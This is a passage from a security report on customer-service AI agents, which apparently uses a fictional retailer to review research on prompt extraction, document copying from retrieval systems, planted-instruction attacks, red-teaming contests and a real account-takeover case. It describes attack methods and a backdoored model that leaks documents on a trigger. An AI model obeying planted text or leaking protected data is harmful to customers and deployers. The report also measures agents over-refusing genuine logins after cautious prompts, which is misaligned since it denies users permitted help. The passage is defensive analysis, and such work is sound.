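### Where to enforce access

These experiments are relevant to a dispute about which part of the system should protect data. Alpay and Alpay argue that an access rule in a prompt is only more text for the model to process. They want software to check the tenant before it assembles the input, and to check each action the model proposes before carrying it out. Arceo and Narsing take the same position on search. This position is also consistent with the view of David C at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that some risk of prompt injection will always remain.

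The opposing argument is that an agent can misuse data it was entitled to read. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government about agents that deal with other organisations' agents. They write that agents routinely disclose private information they have been told to withhold, often by being helpful. For example, an agent might share when somebody else is available, or justify a decision in a way that reveals a private commitment.

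Suppose Ben tells Larkfield's agent that he is in hospital until Friday and asks it to delay his delivery. The agent has to tell Kestrel to come after Friday, but it shouldn't say why. An access check on Ben's record can't keep the reason from Kestrel, because the agent is working for Ben and needs to read his message.

Supporters of enforcement in software can fairly reply that Larkfield could give the agent a rebooking tool that accepts only an order number and a date, which leaves no place for the reason. In the refund task, a tool could look up the risk flag itself and return only "send to supervisor", so that the flag never reaches the model. In the Korean partner task, the company could give each partner a form that contains only the fields it may receive. Many apparent failures of judgement come from tools that give the model more information than it needs or let it send more than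 it should.

This answer works less well for free text. The delivery request in the Korean task includes a field for special notes, where a model could write almost anything. In another task, the agent must turn support records and internal documents into public help articles. It has to read about real customers' problems, and no simple check can detect whether a sentence in the article still identifies someone. In Korea's runs, one model met every correctness criterion on this task but only 58.3% of the safety criteria.

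Information can also leak through a series of individually harmless replies. Reid and colleagues point out that the other party can learn from what an agent refuses and what it concedes, so checking each message separately only partly solves the problem. If Larkfield's agent settles most refunds at once but always sends Ben's to a supervisor, Ben may guess that he has been flagged, even though the tool has hidden the flag from the model.

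Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different data in mind. Software can look up whether order 4482 belongs to Ana, so there is no good reason to let a model decide it, and the results with and without access checks strongly favour enforcement in software. Whether a sentence reveals too much about Ben's health depends on its meaning and on who will read it. Larkfield can reduce the number of such decisions by narrowing its tools, but the model will have to make the rest.

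Access checks in live products sometimes fail, and a careful model could also serve as a second barrier when they do. It might notice that a lookup has returned another customer's order and decline to share it. The refusal rates reported by Huang and colleagues suggest that a deployer shouldn't count on this, at least with older models.

### The cost of caution

When a model has to use its own judgment, telling it to be more careful can have drawbacks, which Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) measured in *CredLeakBench*. Their agents are personal assistants that hold an honest user's passwords and account details, and the attackers are fake websites that try to collect them. The experiment therefore tests phishing of agents, not attacks by hostile customers. It is still useful here because it includes recent models and pairs each fake site with a genuine one where the agent should log in.

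In one part of the experiment, the user gives the agent a link and asks it to log in. In another, the user asks it only to sort through an inbox that contains either a phishing message or a genuine request. The table shows how often agents sent account information to a fake site and how often they submitted nothing to a genuine one.

| Model | Asked to log in: leaked to fake site | Asked to log in: no submission to genuine site | Sorting inbox: leaked to fake site | Sorting inbox: no submission to genuine site |
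|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

All six models leaked less when sorting an inbox, but they also completed far fewer genuine logins. Ahmed and colleagues call these missed logins false refusals. That label seems harsh for the inbox tasks, since the user never asked the agent to log in, and many people would prefer an assistant that left logins to them. The tasks with a direct request give a fairer measure of lost usefulness.

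The team also varied how the user worded the request. For GPT-5-mini, a cautious request reduced leaks by 50.5 percentage points compared with a neutral one, but it also reduced genuine logins by 46.9 points. The cautious wording had mostly made the model less likely to act at all. Most of the other models also completed fewer genuine logins after a cautious request, although Qwen3.5-9B completed slightly more while leaking less.

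Giving the agent a fact to check worked better. When the team supplied the official web address and told the agent to compare it with the link, five of the seven models leaked less and completed more genuine logins. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its rate of genuine logins rose by 23.4 percentage points. An agent can therefore be cautious without becoming less useful if it can reliably tell good requests from bad ones.

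Even when agents had the correct address, they often compared the site's name but ignored whether the connection was encrypted. When asked to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 90.6% of cases where the name was right but the connection was unencrypted, compared with 9.4% where the name was misspelled by one letter. A program could check both the name and the encryption before every submission, without using judgement.

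Refusing a bad request may also leave the user's real problem unsolved. In a third part of the experiment, a phishing message concerned a genuine unfinished task, and the agent could find the real site in its stored records or an earlier email. The models reached the real site without leaking anything in only 0% to 27.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 never leaked anything in this part, but it also never reached the real site.

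A line in Larkfield's system prompt urging the agent to be careful with personal data might have a similar effect to the cautious requests. Ana would find it harder to get Ben's address, but Ben might also find it harder to change his own.

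## Experiments on extracting instructions, documents and decision rules

Software can check whether an order belongs to the person asking about it. A company's own instructions, manuals and rules are harder to protect, because the agent needs them to serve every customer. A user may get the agent to recite its system prompt, copy the documents it searches, or work out a rule from its decisions.

### Early attacks on system prompts

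In 2023, simple requests were enough to extract most prompts. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) gave 11 language models prompts from known collections and sent up to 105 requests to repeat each prompt. A program then picked the reply most likely to be the real prompt. This reply contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens, in order, for 68% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. For GPT-4 the rate was 86%, and extracting one prompt cost less than a dollar.

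Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, attacked custom GPTs already in use. These are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and files. The team extracted the instructions of 210 out of 216 (97.2%) within three attempts on each. They also obtained files from all 24 that they tested for file leaks.

The defences of the time did not work well. Zhang and colleagues tried a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. It completely stopped their original attack on GPT-4 and two other models. They then told models to disguise the text, and recovered 68% to 80% of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B despite the filter. This recovered almost nothing from the much smaller Alpaca-7B, which was not capable enough to follow the instructions.

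Yu and colleagues had four experts attack GPTs whose instructions told them to refuse extraction requests. They write that the experts succeeded in all cases within ten tries, but their table shows that three experts failed on one of the four targets. That target had no tool for running code, so removing unneeded tools may have helped.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model asked for its instructions may make up plausible ones. A tester who works for the deployer can compare the reply with the real prompt, or search the reply for a canary such as the £83.40 ceiling in Larkfield's test copy. An outside attacker usually has to check whether several different requests produce the same text, which makes it less likely that the model invented it. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on 16,000 extractions to make this judgement. More than 90% of the extractions the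 classifier accepted were real for every model whose results they plotted except Alpaca-7B.

Agreement between replies is much weaker evidence of extraction when they share only a general meaning. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report extracting instructions from all 41 commercial models they attacked. They counted an extraction as a success if the model's descriptions of its instructions were similar enough across repeated and varied requests. By their own grading, only 2% of the extractions were word for word, 29% contained specific rules, and 68% gave a basic identity and general guidelines, such as being helpful and honest. A model could produce that kind of description from its training, even if it had no hidden prompt.

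In the same experiment, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of these never named the right one, whichever technique the attacker used.

In two cases, Zheng and colleagues could check an extraction against another source. xAI had published the prompt of its Grok model, and the extracted version scored 0.89 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, they compared their results with prompts that someone else had recovered from the software, and found the same restrictions. These checks show that the method can work, but they don't confirm the generic descriptions from other models.

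Even a tester who has the real prompt can choose a misleading measure. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. On a common measure of word overlap, a version telling the agent to refuse to do this scored 84 out of 100, while a faithful rewording scored 27.

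Li and colleagues prefer to count how many of the prompt's key terms an attacker recovers. This measure is better, but it doesn't count anything the model adds. In one test on a fictional stock-control bot, the extracted prompt scored 100% for key terms but also listed duties, such as regulatory compliance, that the real prompt never mentioned. A tester should count invented content as well, because a competitor couldn't tell which parts to believe.

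### Newer models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that extraction still works on most products and models, though much less well on the newest models. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable.

In their own experiment, the researchers put a random 16-character code in the system prompt and told the model never to reveal it. An extraction counted only if the exact code appeared in a reply, so invented text could not count. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, guided by a researcher, attacked 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies.

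The agent got the code from 296 models, or 86% of those that could be tested. Another 17 couldn't be tested. Much of this took little skill, since asking for the instructions in French worked on 116 models and asking in simpler English worked on 67 of the remaining models.

The 50 models that did not reveal the code include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and every other OpenAI model from GPT-5.5 onwards. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 revealed it. After the easier targets had revealed the code, about 2,700 more conversations produced only one further success, so the newest models seem much harder to attack. But an older open-weight model, Hermes 3 405B, did not reveal it either, and nor did GPT-5, although GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did. Luck may have played a part. Serpa and colleagues caution that a failed attack shows only that the techniques they tried didn't work.

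A deployer also can't assume that its own prompt is as safe as the code was. The code was a meaningless string, so there was no reason for a model's reply to include it. But Larkfield's agent may need to explain to a customer why a refund has to go to staff, and the most natural explanation includes the ceiling.

Telling a model not to reveal its prompt helps, but estimates of how much depend on the measure. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, a simple instruction reduced the similarity between extracted and real prompts by 6.0% on average, and a long description of known attack techniques reduced it by 18.4%. When Li and colleagues added a simple instruction to prompts on GPT-4o, similarity fell from 81% to 73%, but the share of key terms recovered by their attack fell from 50% to 15%. The similarity score greatly understated how well the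 instruction protected specific content, and the same may be true of Zheng and colleagues' result.

Larkfield should therefore include such an instruction, which takes almost no effort to add, but shouldn't rely on it. Li and colleagues did not design their attack to get around the defence, and all 296 models that revealed Serpa and colleagues' code had been instructed to protect it.

### Does a stolen prompt help the next attack?

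Li and colleagues also tested whether an extracted prompt makes a later injection more likely to succeed. They tried to make GPT-4o output a fixed phrase. The injection succeeded 13.3% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.7% with one.

This is weaker evidence for keeping prompts secret than it appears, because the two injections also had different wording. The weakest extraction method in the comparison recovered only 0.3% of the key terms, but injections that used its output still succeeded 40.7% of the time, so much of the improvement probably came from the wording. A fairer test would keep the wording fixed and compare the real prompt with an unrelated one of the same length.

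Nakash and colleagues' airline experiment is better evidence that inside knowledge helps an attacker, because theirs did worse without the policy, but even there the effect was modest.

### Copying the documents behind retrieval

An attacker can try to copy a document collection by asking a question that triggers a search, then asking the model to repeat what the search returned. According to *Pirates of the RAG* (2024), Zeng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues, among others, showed that models could be made to do this. The paper automates the attack with a program, built from freely available models, that writes queries meant to cover as much of the collection as possible. *LeakDojo* (2026) describes a similar attacker, who wants as many passages as possible from a limited number of queries.

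The number of queries matters as much as the success of each one. Suppose a collection has N passages and each query returns m of them at random. After n queries, the attacker can expect to have seen

share recovered = 1 − (1 − m/N)^n

If each query returns five random passages from a collection of 1,000, 100 queries recover about 39% of the collection and 600 recover about 95%. Real search tends to return popular passages repeatedly, which slows down a careless attacker. A careful attacker uses each answer to choose a new topic, and could in principle recover the whole collection in 200 queries. Testers who report only that the agent leaked a passage leave out most of what the deployer needs to know, such as how much of the collection an attacker could recover and in how many queries.

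The attacker must also choose between exact copying and paraphrase. *RAGLeak* (2026) notes that exact copying is accurate but easy to detect by comparing the reply with the source, while a paraphrase overlaps less with the source but may lose or change details. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) divides the defences into those that reject suspicious requests before the search and those that summarise or filter the retrieved text before the user sees it.

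Neither kind of defence does much against a patient competitor who asks ordinary questions. Suppose Larkfield spent years writing a detailed guide to repairing kitchenware. A competitor could ask 200 questions, such as how to fix a loose kettle lid or a dented pan. Any customer might ask one of these, so the system has no reason to reject it, and the answers are already paraphrases. To measure how much of the guide leaks this way, a tester could list 100 facts from it in advance, then count how many the answers reveal correctly and how many they get wrong.

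Larkfield can limit how many questions each account may ask, though a competitor can open more accounts. It can't forbid the individual answers, because the guide exists to help customers with repairs. Customers never need supplier contracts, so an access check on the search should keep those out of the model's input.

*When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) cites one study that extracted files from 1,000 custom GPTs with a success rate of 41.2%, and another that tried to download the original files and mostly failed. The paper attributes the failures to the platform's access control, which could block file downloads even though the model could still reveal text it had read.

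*RAGLeak* describes an attack on deployers that run downloaded models. Somebody tampers with the model before the deployer installs it. The model behaves normally until a user enters a secret trigger, and then outputs the retrieved documents in encoded form. Ordinary test questions would not set off the attack, and a search for canaries could miss the leak because the documents are encoded.

### Testing whether a document is there

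Sometimes an attacker already has a document and only wants to know whether the company has it too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in retrieval systems, covers this kind of attack.

Suppose a rival courier has obtained a draft contract from Kestrel and wants to know whether Larkfield received it. The rival asks the agent about details that appear only in the draft and about similar details the rival has invented. If the agent does noticeably better on the real details, Larkfield probably has the draft. Refusals can also reveal that Larkfield has the draft, if the agent replies "I can't discuss that contract" about the real one and "I have no record of that" about an invented one.

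A rival can't be certain that the system's output came from the document, because the model may have guessed the text or been trained on it. A tester can find out by comparing two copies of the system that differ only in whether they hold the document.

### Finding a refund ceiling in ten questions

Rules can leak even if the model never reveals a word of its instructions. Suppose a customer has spent £1,000 at Larkfield on a single order and says that many of the items arrived damaged. The agent pays refunds up to the secret ceiling and passes larger ones to staff. The customer can choose how much to claim, and each time asks for an amount near the middle of the range that is still possible. With the test copy's ceiling of £83.40, the conversations go like this:

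| Question | Amount requested | Agent's answer | The ceiling must be between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £500 | Needs staff | £0 and £500 |
| 2 | £250 | Needs staff | £0 and £250 |
| 3 | £125 | Needs staff | £0 and £125 |
| 4 | £63 | Can refund | £63 and £125 |
| 5 | £94 | Needs staff | £63 and £94 |
| 6 | £78 | Can refund | £78 and £94 |
| 7 | £86 | Needs staff | £78 and £86 |
| 8 | £82 | Can refund | £82 and £86 |
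| 9 | £84 | Needs staff | £82 and £84 |
| 10 | £83 | Can refund | £83 and £84 |

Each truthful answer halves the range, so n answers reduce a range of width W to W/2^n. Ten answers reduce a £1,000 range to about 98p, and 17 would find the ceiling to the penny. If the agent asks for confirmation before it pays, as Salesforce recommends, the customer may be able to decline each refund and ask about another amount.

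The tester has to measure how much the replies in the table reveal together, because no single reply is a leak. A customer who asks for £500 has to be told that staff will handle the request, and that answer rules out only half of the possible ceilings. A canary search would find nothing, since the agent never mentions £83.40. Comparing two copies of the system with different ceilings doesn't help much either, because the copies are supposed to treat some requests differently.

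This requires records that span sessions. For every request, the tester should record the amount, the answer, the policy version and any facts that could have affected the decision, such as the age of the order. The tester also needs to know which accounts might belong to the same person, for example because they share a payment card or an address. For comparable requests, the highest amount accepted and the lowest amount refused give the range an attacker could have worked out.

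Larkfield can set a minimum width in advance for this range of possible ceilings. If the minimum is £20, the attack in the table succeeds at the sixth question. A limit of three refund quotes per account would leave one customer with a range of £125, but anyone combining the answers from four accounts would have 12.

An inconsistent agent is somewhat harder to exploit. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only 35% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to 75%. Such errors are therefore weak protection, and they also give honest customers wrong answers. Having staff review a random sample of refunds below the ceiling would be better, because it makes the ceiling harder to find and less useful to a fraudster who has found it.

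These figures come from arithmetic and don't measure how often the method would work on a live agent. Li and colleagues' stock-control bot is close to this kind of target. Their attack recovered the bot's rule, which is to forecast demand when fewer than ten units remain and order more if it expects high demand. But the attack got the bot to describe its instructions, so the result doesn't show how many decisions a user would have to observe to infer the rule.

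### Should a system prompt be a secret?

OWASP, which publishes widely used security guidance, lists system prompt leakage among its top ten risks for applications built on language models. Serpa and colleagues quote its advice that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. OWASP also tells developers to keep passwords and keys out of the prompt.

Deployers have a commercial reason to disagree. Zhang and colleagues point out that many products run on a model anyone can rent, so the prompt may be the most valuable part, and people buy and sell prompts on marketplaces. Yu and colleagues warn that someone who steals both a custom GPT's prompt and its files could copy it and claim to own it.

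Both sides have a point, because they are concerned with different losses. A company can want to keep its prompt from competitors and still design its system so that a leak harms no customer. Secrecy may also slow down an attacker. But it is a mistake to let an access rule depend on secrecy, because a thief who has never read the prompt may still use a persuasive story to get past a check that exists only there.

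The commercial value of secrecy also varies. Serpa and colleagues describe public collections containing the prompts of more than 30 AI products, and xAI published Grok's itself. A general assistant's prompt may be worth little to a competitor that lacks the model. A small company whose whole product is a carefully written prompt has more to lose, and has no obvious way to keep the prompt's contents out of the model's input.

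Larkfield can move its refund ceiling from the prompt to the refund tool. If the tool returns only "paid" or "send to staff", no attack on the prompt can reveal the figure, but the customer with the £1,000 order could still find it in ten questions by using those responses to narrow the range.

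## Public competitions with human attackers

Attack programs such as CRAFT follow a built-in method, while people can try whatever occurs to them. Several organisations have therefore offered the public prizes for breaking AI agents. In the largest of these contests, only training and a system prompt protected the models. In others, attackers also had to get past filters.

### The agent red-teaming challenge of 2025

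The AI security company Gray Swan ran a challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI laboratories as sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, and that more than 62,000 succeeded.

The organisers built 44 simulated deployments, each with its own system prompt, tools and goal for the attacker. In one, a medical clerk agent could look up the records of 100 patients, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's record. The system prompt told the agent to open only the current user's record, but the lookup tool accepted any patient's number, so the model's judgement was the only protection. A lookup tool that takes the user's ID from the session, as Salesforce's order lookup does, would have stopped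 this attack.

The organizers released new goals and new kinds of agent in four weekly waves. The models were anonymous. Participants saw the agent's response immediately and could revise their attack. The $171,800 prize fund rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model.

Programs checked the tool calls to judge whether some goals had been met, such as getting the agent to write to another user's record. Three language models voted on goals that depended on meaning. Participants could appeal a limited number of rejections a day. A stronger model reviewed each appeal, and if it refused, the participant could ask AISI for a human decision.

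Some participants fooled the judges. One, who had to make an agent speak French against its system prompt, got it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. Another had to make a sales agent knowingly charge more than the legal limit of $35 for a vial of insulin. The participant claimed that the vials were ten times as concentrated, and the agent sold them at $350 each. Zou and colleagues count this as a judging error because the agent had been led to think the price was legal. A deployer should still count it as a failure, because an agent that drops a pricing rule when a customer invents a fact will also drop a refund rule.

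### Success per session and per attempt

The table shows the percentage of sessions in which indirect and direct attacks succeeded.

| Attacker's goal | Indirect | Direct | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent take a forbidden action | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Obtain confidential data | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Make the agent write forbidden content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Give the agent a conflicting objective, such as illegal pricing | not tested | 7.0% | 7.0% |
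| Any of these goals | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

The 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts amount to a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. This is compatible with the overall rate per session because a session can contain several attempts. If both rates count the same successes, there were roughly 490,000 sessions, averaging 3.7 attempts each.

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the two kinds of scenario had different goals and the organisers planted the indirect attack text where the agent would read it. On a live service, an attacker would first have to get the text into the right record and then wait for somebody to ask about it. These extra steps give Larkfield little protection, because Kestrel's dispatchers can write notes on the orders they deliver and customers often ask where their parcels are.

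### Attacks that carry over to other models

Every model failed at least once on every goal. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks to form a benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the challenge. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the goals with one attack per goal, and most models failed on nearly all the goals with ten. These rates are high partly because every attack had already worked on some model. They apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks, which is realistic if people share them.

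Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same company often had the same weaknesses. One template, with only the request changed each time, worked on 58% of the goals with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. If a deployer switches to a second model when the first one fails, the same attack may therefore work on both.

More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the link was weak. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning but differed substantially in robustness. Newer models did little better than older ones. Deployers therefore can't use a model's general ability or release date to infer how well it will resist a hostile customer.

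### The competition on planted instructions

Gray Swan's next large competition covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

In most scenarios, the agent had to take a harmful action and give no sign of it in its final reply. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a planted instruction makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

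Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate the risk to a deployer because an attack counted as successful only if it was also hidden. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those. If a planted note makes Larkfield's agent change the email address on Ben's account, Ben may lose the account even if the agent mentions the change.

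The attackers had several advantages. They could see the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action to cause. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off their filters and disabled extended reasoning on ten of the 13 models. But attackers could plant only one piece of text per attempt and could not follow it up. Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text. Attackers kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, and more skilled or patient ones might have done better.

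Attacker skill seems to have mattered a great deal. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A team of ten testers hired by a deployer might not include anyone this skilled.

The team then ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. Testing a robust model with attacks collected from a less robust one will give a deployer a misleadingly good result. Capability was again a poor guide to robustness. The correlation between a model's science score and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with 13 models.

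### Has robustness improved?

Overall, 3.4% of attempts succeeded in 2025 and 3.2% in the later competition. These rates can't be compared to measure progress, because the later competition had only indirect attacks and usually required concealment.

The share of goals that attackers achieved at least once is more encouraging. In 2025, attackers achieved every goal against every model, but in the later competition they succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Part of this difference probably comes from the number of attempts, which averaged about 1,860 per model and goal in 2025 but only about 320 per scenario on Opus.

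Running the same attacks on an old model and its successor gives the clearest evidence of improvement. The 2,679 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison put the older model at a disadvantage because participants had written some of the attacks, at most 369, against it. Even if all of those worked again, the rest must have succeeded against it about 36% of the time. However, nobody had adapted the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro, so the 16% figure does not show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

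Vendors also report progress on their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes agent tests run without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. But the improvement at ignoring planted text did not extend to refusing hostile users. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some situations, and in the agent tests it refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated.

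*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says that, in OpenAI's newest reported results, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If each indirect attempt independently has a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 24 tries. Whether the figure can be read this way depends on how many attempts OpenAI's attackers had, how good they were and which safeguards were on. Standard tests may also have become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the common robustness evaluations as saturated by the company's latest models, and presents an automated attacker meant to find weaknesses those evaluations miss.

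Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison of current models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in Gray Swan's indirect injection tests, the probability of compromise "across 15 different attacks" was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* calls the same numbers attack success rates and adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If 2.3% is the chance that at least one of the 15 attacks works, Argon is very robust. If it is the average for a single attack, and the attacks are independent, trying all 15 gives about a 29% chance of success. A deployer would need to know which of these the figure measures and whether the vendors' filters were on.

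The best models have therefore become harder to attack, measured by the share of attacks that succeed and the share of goals that attackers reach. A deployer's own model may not have improved, because the gap between the best and worst current models is very large.

### A contest over secrets in prompts

Gray Swan's competitions left out a deployer's other defences, such as filters on the agent's replies. An older contest, described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024), focused on these. Teams hid a six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B, then tried to extract each other's secrets. A defence could combine instructions to the model, a filter written in code and a second language model that edited the reply.

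Teams submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44 after checking that the model could still answer ordinary questions. Attackers broke all 44 at least once. They extracted a secret in only 4% of the 137,063 chats, so a defence could stop nearly every attack and still leak its secret.

The attackers succeeded largely by adapting. All three winning defences put fake secrets in the prompt as decoys. Attackers noticed that the decoys never changed and told the model to ignore them. When a filter removed the secret from replies, attackers asked for it in a form the filter didn't recognise. Longer conversations also helped, as 15% of successful chats had four or more attacker messages, compared with about 6% of unsuccessful ones.

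The models are obsolete, but the method is still useful to deployers. Attackers could practise without limit on copies with random secrets before making a limited number of attempts on the real one. A fraudster can do much the same by opening a few throwaway accounts to practise on before attacking their real target.

### What a defence costs honest users

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) measured how much defences interfere with legitimate use. They work for Lakera, an AI security company that runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. For this study, they randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks, and varied the order of the defences. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in October and November 2024.

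Combining the defences worked well. Of the players who reached the level that had all of them, between 2.9% and 6.4% got the password, depending on the chatbot's task. Adapting to the attacker helped further. In the team's simulation, ending a session after three flagged messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had slipped past every individual defence. At Larkfield, such a limit would have to apply to the account rather than the individual chat.

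The same limit can shut out honest customers. The team tested the defences on 1,000 ordinary chat messages and on 60 legitimate requests written to look suspicious, and the effect on legitimate use differed greatly between the two sets. Larkfield's customers might send messages like those in either set. For example, someone might write "ignore my last message, I need the code again" with no intent to attack. The team also had to assemble longer user sessions from unrelated single messages, so the results can't show how often a real customer would be cut off.

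With a strict system prompt, the chatbot gave noticeably shorter and different answers to harmless questions even when it didn't refuse them. The shorter answers may be just as good, but a count of false refusals would miss any loss of quality, so Larkfield should also check whether customers still get the help they need.

### Attackers and defenders who both adapt

In *LLMail-Inject*, a competition run by Microsoft and its partners, 839 participants tried to make a simulated assistant send a message by hiding instructions in emails to it (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past the defences and trigger the right tool with the right contents. Participants knew in general how the defences worked, but they couldn't see the model's output. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and invited new attacks, so both sides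 could learn from the earlier attempts.

In the first phase, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 submissions passed every step. Avoiding detection seems to have made attacks weaker, as the model called the tool in about 19% of the attacks a detector caught but only 4% of those it missed. Among teams that eventually succeeded, the first success came after an average of 89 tries against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as judge. The number of tries varied so much between teams that a few very persistent ones may account for much of the difference.

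The attacks were also harder to detect in the second phase. The original text classifier caught 60.4% of the effective attacks from the first phase but only 42.5% of those from the second. The judge still caught 96.5%, down from 99.4%. No attack in the second phase beat GPT-4o mini with all the defences combined, but the organisers had changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which changes were responsible.

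The organisers tuned the detectors to raise false alarms on less than 5% of harmless test material. That could still be too many for a retailer such as Larkfield, where a 5% rate would interrupt 250 of 5,000 valid requests a month. One defence marked untrusted text by replacing the spaces with other characters. Almost no attack on the small Phi-3 model then succeeded when the input contained many emails, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't read the marked text, in which case it couldn't have helped an honest user either.

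Attacks from the contest also worked on models that had done well in other tests. Meta's SecAlign, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, failed less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks but 32% of the time on the contest's emails. In general, published defences have done worse against attackers who adapt to them than in their original tests.

### Contestants and criminals

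Prizes and open entry attract unusually skilled people, and a crowd tries far more ideas than a small test team. However, the 2025 prize fund comes to less than $3 per successful attack, and a criminal could make more from one improper refund. Someone who could repeat the fraud hundreds of times would have reason to work much harder than most contestants.

But contestants could also fail as often as they liked. Nobody closed their accounts, sent their refund claims to a fraud team or reported them to the police. These measures probably deter many dishonest customers, and they limit how many tries the others get. A company that takes none of them faces attackers under conditions close to those of a competition.

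The tools and data were simulated too, so the results could overstate or understate the risk to a live system. A live refund tool might reject a call that a simulated one accepts, and a live account might contain old notes or badly labelled documents that no organiser thought to include. Larkfield can use the competitions to choose a model and collect attacks worth trying, but it has to run those attacks against its own tools to learn whether any would result in a payment.

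## Attacks by outsiders on systems in use

For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, outsiders used an AI support tool to take over real Instagram accounts. They had not been invited to test the tool. The evidence about this case is unusually good because Meta, Instagram's owner, reported it to US state authorities.

### What Meta's assistant could do

Meta began testing an AI support assistant on Facebook in December 2025. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) also described better recognition of users' usual devices and locations, and an optional selfie video for people who needed to prove their identity.

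The wider launch followed in March. Meta (2026) listed password resets and profile changes among the assistant's functions on Facebook, with Instagram to come later. Meta's product page *Customer support* also lists changes to contact information. Meta began offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in to Facebook or Instagram, at first in selected cases in the US and Canada.

Helping people who can't log in is the riskiest of these jobs. The tool must be able to restore access to users' accounts, which makes it a potential confused deputy, and it can't use a login to verify who is asking. The usual substitute is to send a link or code to the email address already on the account, since a stranger normally can't read the owner's email.

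### The missing check

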